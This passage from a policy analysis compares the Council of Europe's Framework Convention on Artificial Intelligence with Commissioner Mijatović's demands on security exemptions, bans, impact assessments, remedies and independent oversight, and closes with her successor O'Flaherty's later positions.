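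In the negotiations, the EU also sought to make the Convention consistent with its AI Act, according to the Council of the EU. Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for security and defence. The exemption was therefore only partly a concession to the United States. This weakens the argument that negotiators accepted it in exchange for a wider membership, although Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, is probably right that stricter human rights treaties tend to attract fewer states.

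Secrecy is a better argument for an exemption. During the AI Act negotiations, governments successfully argued that listing certain police systems in a public database would reveal their capabilities to criminals and hostile states. Jurić considers this concern even more serious for intelligence services. Secrecy is a good reason not to tell the public, or the target, how a surveillance system works, but it is not a reason to exempt a service from assessing the system's risks internally or from review by a judge or inspector cleared to see secret material.

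The Council of Europe already had a model for making this distinction in its data protection treaty, Convention 108, which, as Jurić explains, has no general exception for national security. The modernised version lets governments limit particular duties, such as telling people how their data is used, when national security requires it. They must still submit their national security work to independent and effective review. A similar clause in the AI treaty would have protected secrets and come much closer to what Mijatović asked for.

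## Firm obligations, bans, remedies and independent oversight

In March 2024, Mijatović also demanded unambiguous obligations, common criteria for banning unacceptable risks, and an effective remedy that includes human review. Her March statement left out independent oversight, which she had described in detail in 2023. The adopted treaty deals with all four subjects but leaves most of the detail to each Party.

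### Unambiguous obligations

In her 2023 review for the Council of Europe, Mijatović found that governments often failed to enforce human rights rules on AI and supervised AI only sporadically. She also said that a state is no less responsible when a system is opaque. If a welfare office refuses a benefit based on the output of an algorithm that its staff do not understand, the state must still ensure that the refusal follows lawful criteria and that someone can review it.

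The duties in the adopted text vary in strength:

| What each Party must do | Subject |
|---|---|
| Take "measures to ensure" a result | Consistency with human rights obligations (Article 4), transparency and oversight (Article 8), accountability (Article 9), privacy (Article 11) |
| Take measures "with a view to ensuring" a result | Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) |
| "Seek to ensure" or "seek to protect" something | Democratic processes (Article 5), telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 15), public consultation (Article 19) |
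| Take measures "to promote" something, "as appropriate" | Reliability (Article 12) |

Article 4 is among the treaty's firmest obligations, but it mainly repeats duties that states already have under their human rights treaties and national laws. Article 8 adds more by obliging Parties to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for AI. But according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), oversight can take the form of ethical guidelines and codes of practice as well as laws and supervisory bodies. Mijatović had criticised governments for relying on ethical guidelines. The drafters kept the principles general so that Parties could apply them flexibly as circumstances change.

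The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made a similar criticism two days before Mijatović's statement. The EDPS, who belonged to the EU delegation at the talks, accepted that national legal systems need some flexibility, but found the draft so general and "largely declarative" that states would inevitably apply it differently. The law scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, later concluded from the negotiation documents that the level of protection had fallen during the talks.

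The Convention partly meets this demand. Its obligations are legally binding, but several are so open-ended that it would be hard to show a government had broken them.

### Criteria for bans

Mijatović's 2023 review suggests the criteria she had in mind. An authority should first reduce a system's risks to human rights, then ask whether the remaining risks are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. If they are not, the state has no legal justification for accepting them. Her March statement did not set out a test, but she wanted the criteria to apply "across states parties", so that governments would not each set different limits.

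Under Article 16(4), each Party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government therefore decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them or take a milder measure. The Explanatory Report adds that a government should consider a ban only when it finds an unacceptable risk, and may first look for ways to reduce that risk. The government should also provide for reviews so that it can lift a ban once the risk has fallen. The report gives governments more guidance on when to refrain from a ban than on which uses to ban.

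For example, a government might score people on their social behaviour and give those with low scores worse access to public housing. The EU's AI Act bans many schemes of this kind. Another Party could decide that its scheme was compatible with human rights, and Article 16(4) would then require nothing further. Residents could still challenge the scheme under other human rights law, but the Convention would give them no common rule to cite.

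The EDPS was "deeply concerned" that the draft contained no red lines, meaning uses of AI that the treaty itself would prohibit. The draft and its commentary also lacked clear criteria and examples to guide governments. The EDPS went further than Mijatović, who asked the negotiators for criteria but not for particular bans in the text. On 15 March, the day after the talks ended, Equinet (2024), the network of equality bodies, listed several elements that CAHAI had agreed but the final text omitted, including criteria for red lines.

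The Convention makes governments consider bans but gives them no shared standard for deciding. A fixed list of bans might miss new uses and become outdated, which is a reasonable objection to having one. That objection is less convincing against general criteria, which governments could apply to systems that did not exist when they signed.

### Impact assessments and HUDERIA

Mijatović's 2023 recommendations also called for public authorities to carry out mandatory human rights impact assessments before and after an AI system goes into use, and to publish the process and the results. She wanted the assessments to cover all human rights, and gave the example of software that moderates online content. Wrongly removing someone's posts restricts their free expression, but the removals may also feed into software that screens job applicants, and a blocked account can cut the person off from groups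 they belong to. An assessment limited to free expression would miss these other effects.

She also cited a 2020 ruling in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that police using face recognition had not properly assessed its effects on data protection and equality. The case supports her argument for assessing systems in advance, but it also shows that a legal duty to do so does not guarantee that it is done well.

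Article 16 requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems. These measures must:

- take account of how severe and how likely the possible harm is;
- apply throughout a system's life, with continued monitoring;
- include written records of the risks and of how those responsible manage them;
- where appropriate, consider the views of people whose rights the system may affect and require testing before first use.

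This is close to what Mijatović wanted, but the Explanatory Report leaves governments several ways to do less. They can sort systems into risk categories by law and require individual assessments only for some. They can adjust the requirements to what different kinds of company can manage, whereas Mijatović wanted strict enforcement whatever the developer's size. Publishing the assessments is also optional, so a city could comply with the Convention without releasing its assessment of a program that predicts which families need a visit from social workers.

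Article 16 also does not prescribe a method. CAI adopted one, the HUDERIA methodology, at its meeting of 26–28 November 2024. HUDERIA's users first examine the system and its context to decide how closely they need to assess it. They consult the people it may affect, assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and write a plan to reduce or remove those risks. If a hiring system proves biased against a group, the plan might be to adjust the algorithm or add human oversight, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024). The users then repeat the assessment regularly, because the technology and its surroundings may change. The Council of Europe planned to add a HUDERIA Model in 2025, with supporting materials and more detailed tools.

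The HUDERIA method starts from human rights, which addresses Mijatović's objection to assessments based on vague ethics. But a government can join the Convention and use another method.

### Remedies and human review

Mijatović thought states should prevent violations rather than wait for victims to seek a remedy. She still devoted a chapter of her 2023 review to remedies, because the cases she had found showed how badly they worked.

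In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down a law that allowed the Dutch government to use a risk model to look for welfare fraud, because the law violated the right to privacy. Mijatović's account of the case also describes mistaken repayment demands that ruined families, but these belong mainly to a separate scandal over childcare benefits. Both cases show the danger of treating people as suspects because of a risk score. The Dutch data protection authority later punished the tax administration with two fines, but these did not compensate the families. It fined the administration €2.75 million for using a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal, and €3.7 million for unlawfully processing personal data in a fraud database for six years.

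Also in 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that a food-delivery company's algorithm, which set the conditions on which riders could get work, indirectly discriminated against them. An apparently neutral rule had put some riders at a particular disadvantage. The riders won, but the court complained that the company had prevented a closer examination by not disclosing how it calculated each rider's statistics.

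Mijatović drew two lessons from such cases. One was that remedies came late. First rulings took several years, and the privacy organisation noyb reported that some of its complaints against online platforms had waited over three years for a final decision. The other was that claimants and courts lacked the information they needed to understand the systems. She suspected that there were few cases more because people lacked information than because there was little harm. This is plausible, since people cannot complain about a system they do not know exists, but the number of cases alone does not prove it. She recommended, among other things, shifting the burden of proof in discrimination cases, so that the user of the algorithm would have to show that it was fair. She also suggested letting groups of victims seek redress together.

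**Article 14** addresses the lack of information most directly. Each Party must ensure that "accessible and effective remedies" exist for human rights violations resulting from AI, as far as its international obligations require them. To support this, its measures must ensure that:

- someone documents relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and provides it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
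- this information is sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed";
- they have an effective possibility to complain to a competent authority.

If a country applied Article 14 to companies, such rules could give the court and the riders in a case like the one in Bologna the calculation criteria they lacked. But governments decide what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision. According to the Explanatory Report, they must also balance transparency against other interests, including trade secrets, which Mijatović had identified as an obstacle to enforcement. The Convention sets no time limits and does not shift the burden of proof. Public interest organisations can bring complaints only where national law allows it.

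Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" when an AI system significantly affects human rights. It does not mention human review, but according to the commentary, the safeguards should include human oversight, such as review before or after the decision by a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. This guidance is useful, but Mijatović asked for the Convention itself to protect the right to human review explicitly.

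She also wanted the remedy to match Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority. Article 14 of the AI treaty deliberately uses similar legal language, and the commentary refers to Article 13 alongside the equivalent rules in UN and inter-American treaties. This suits a treaty open to states outside Europe, but the standard then depends partly on which other treaties a Party has joined.

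Equinet complained that the final text omitted an effective way for people to contest the outcomes and use of AI systems. This criticism is somewhat too harsh, because Article 14 requires both the information needed to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority. But it does not set out what the authority must do with the complaint. The Convention largely meets Mijatović's general demand for a remedy, but it meets her specific demand for an express right to human review only through its commentary.

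### Independent oversight

Mijatović saw oversight partly as a way to reduce the need for remedies, since a supervisor can find a problem before anyone goes to court. In her 2023 review, she called for fully independent supervisors with adequate resources and the power to investigate public authorities and companies. She wanted them to handle complaints and be able to suspend a system that had violated human rights. She also wanted courts, regulators and national human rights structures to be able to demand detailed information about a system and, where necessary, order the deletion of data or the destruction of a system built on unlawfully processed data.

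Mijatović doubted that data protection authorities could oversee AI alone, because few have the mandate or expertise to deal with the full range of human rights. National human rights structures could fill part of the gap. In 2017, for example, the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took a bank to a tribunal over automated loan decisions. The tribunal found discrimination on several grounds and imposed a substantial fine.

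Mijatović met these bodies in Amsterdam for two days in March 2023. According to Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe*, participants complained about the lack of information on automated decisions, including those made by public institutions, and discussed how their organisations could help enforce future European laws on AI. Equinet's co-director, Anne Gaspard, and ENNHRI's secretary-general, Debbie Kohner, moderated one of the sessions.

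The two networks also tried to strengthen the Convention directly. ENNHRI and Equinet's *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written on behalf of more than 60 public bodies, proposed changes to the draft chapter on supervision. It recommended that national supervisors have powers to investigate, intervene, decide individual complaints and, where appropriate, impose fines or other administrative sanctions. It also recommended giving them access to source code, subject to strict confidentiality. Mijatović's recommendations in May of that year were largely the same, but they were more specific about stopping a harmful system and less specific about supervision at the international level.

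Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate "one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. These mechanisms must work independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Where practicable, they must cooperate with existing human rights bodies. A government can give the task to an existing body, which may save money and make use of its experience.

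The article does not list any powers, so a supervisor might be unable to suspend a system or obtain its source code. The independence requirement is also looser than it appears, because the Explanatory Report allows oversight functions to be "embedded within particular government bodies" if they are separate enough from those they supervise. A unit inside a digital ministry might therefore qualify, even though Mijatović wanted "full formal and functional independence". The Convention partly meets her demand. Its duty to provide independent oversight is a gain, since in May 2023 she did not know whether the treaty would contain one.

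International supervision is weaker. The Conference of the Parties is made up of the Parties' representatives, so governments review one another's reports. It has no fixed meeting timetable. It can discuss problems, hold public hearings and make non-binding recommendations on interpreting the Convention. ENNHRI and Equinet wanted a Committee of the Parties that could monitor and report on compliance. They also wanted national supervisors to take part in its work and a permanent group of outside experts to advise it. The adopted text allows the Conference to propose ways to involve experts but does not require it to include them.

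### The case for a framework treaty

Supporters of the Convention can reply that a framework treaty is meant to be general, setting common duties and leaving states to work out the details later in national law or further agreements. The preamble says that additional instruments may address specific issues. In March 2024 the Secretary General, Pejčinović Burić, said that the text "strikes the right regulatory balance", according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law framework convention*. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) called the draft a milestone and remarked on the "breakneck speed" of talks among an increasingly diverse group of states. More detailed rules would probably have taken longer to agree.

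The reply is convincing on transparency, because a chatbot on a tax office's website and a system that helps doctors diagnose cancer need different kinds of explanation, and a treaty cannot usefully specify them all. It is less convincing on human review, because the negotiators could have stated a right to it in one sentence and let each country decide who carries out the review and how.

The argument is also weak on bans. The EDPS pointed to the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, which has an additional protocol prohibiting human cloning. A framework can therefore coexist with firm prohibitions, and the Parties to the AI treaty could add a similar protocol. But the treaty does not oblige them to negotiate one, and amending the treaty itself would require every Party's acceptance.

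HUDERIA shows that the framework approach can produce useful detail within months of adoption, even if governments do not have to use it.

### The office's position under O'Flaherty

Mijatović's successor, Michael O'Flaherty, has focused more on getting states to join and apply the Convention. He convened a group of experts in May 2025, and his summary of their discussion, the Council of Europe's *The Human Line* (2025), describes the treaty's flexibility as a way to adapt it to each country. It also reports that the main challenge now is to interpret and apply existing rules, not to write new ones. Because O'Flaherty was summarizing a discussion he chaired, the document may not give his own view on every point.

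O'Flaherty (2025) stated his own position more clearly in *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to parliamentarians in London on 15 December 2025. He called the Convention groundbreaking but warned, "It comes to nothing until it is ratified". He also welcomed HUDERIA and said it deserved to be better known.

The rest of the speech covered AI regulation in general, and much of it resembled what Mijatović had asked for. O'Flaherty wanted strong supervisors, accessible remedies and humans in charge of AI. He found progress on remedies patchy and supervision uneven across Europe. To address this, he proposed giving national human rights institutions a formal role, as Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark had done. In 2026 he recommended that Italy's planned institution also have the power to oversee AI, according to the Council of Europe.

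By May 2026 O'Flaherty was warning of "pushback against robust, enforceable regulation of AI", in the Council of Europe's *A pivotal crossroads and the need for principled leadership* (2026). On 13 November he called for rules on military AI and meaningful human control over the use of force, as Ancsy (2026) reported in *Európa Tanács*. He looked to UN talks in Geneva for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the Convention does not cover because it excludes defence.
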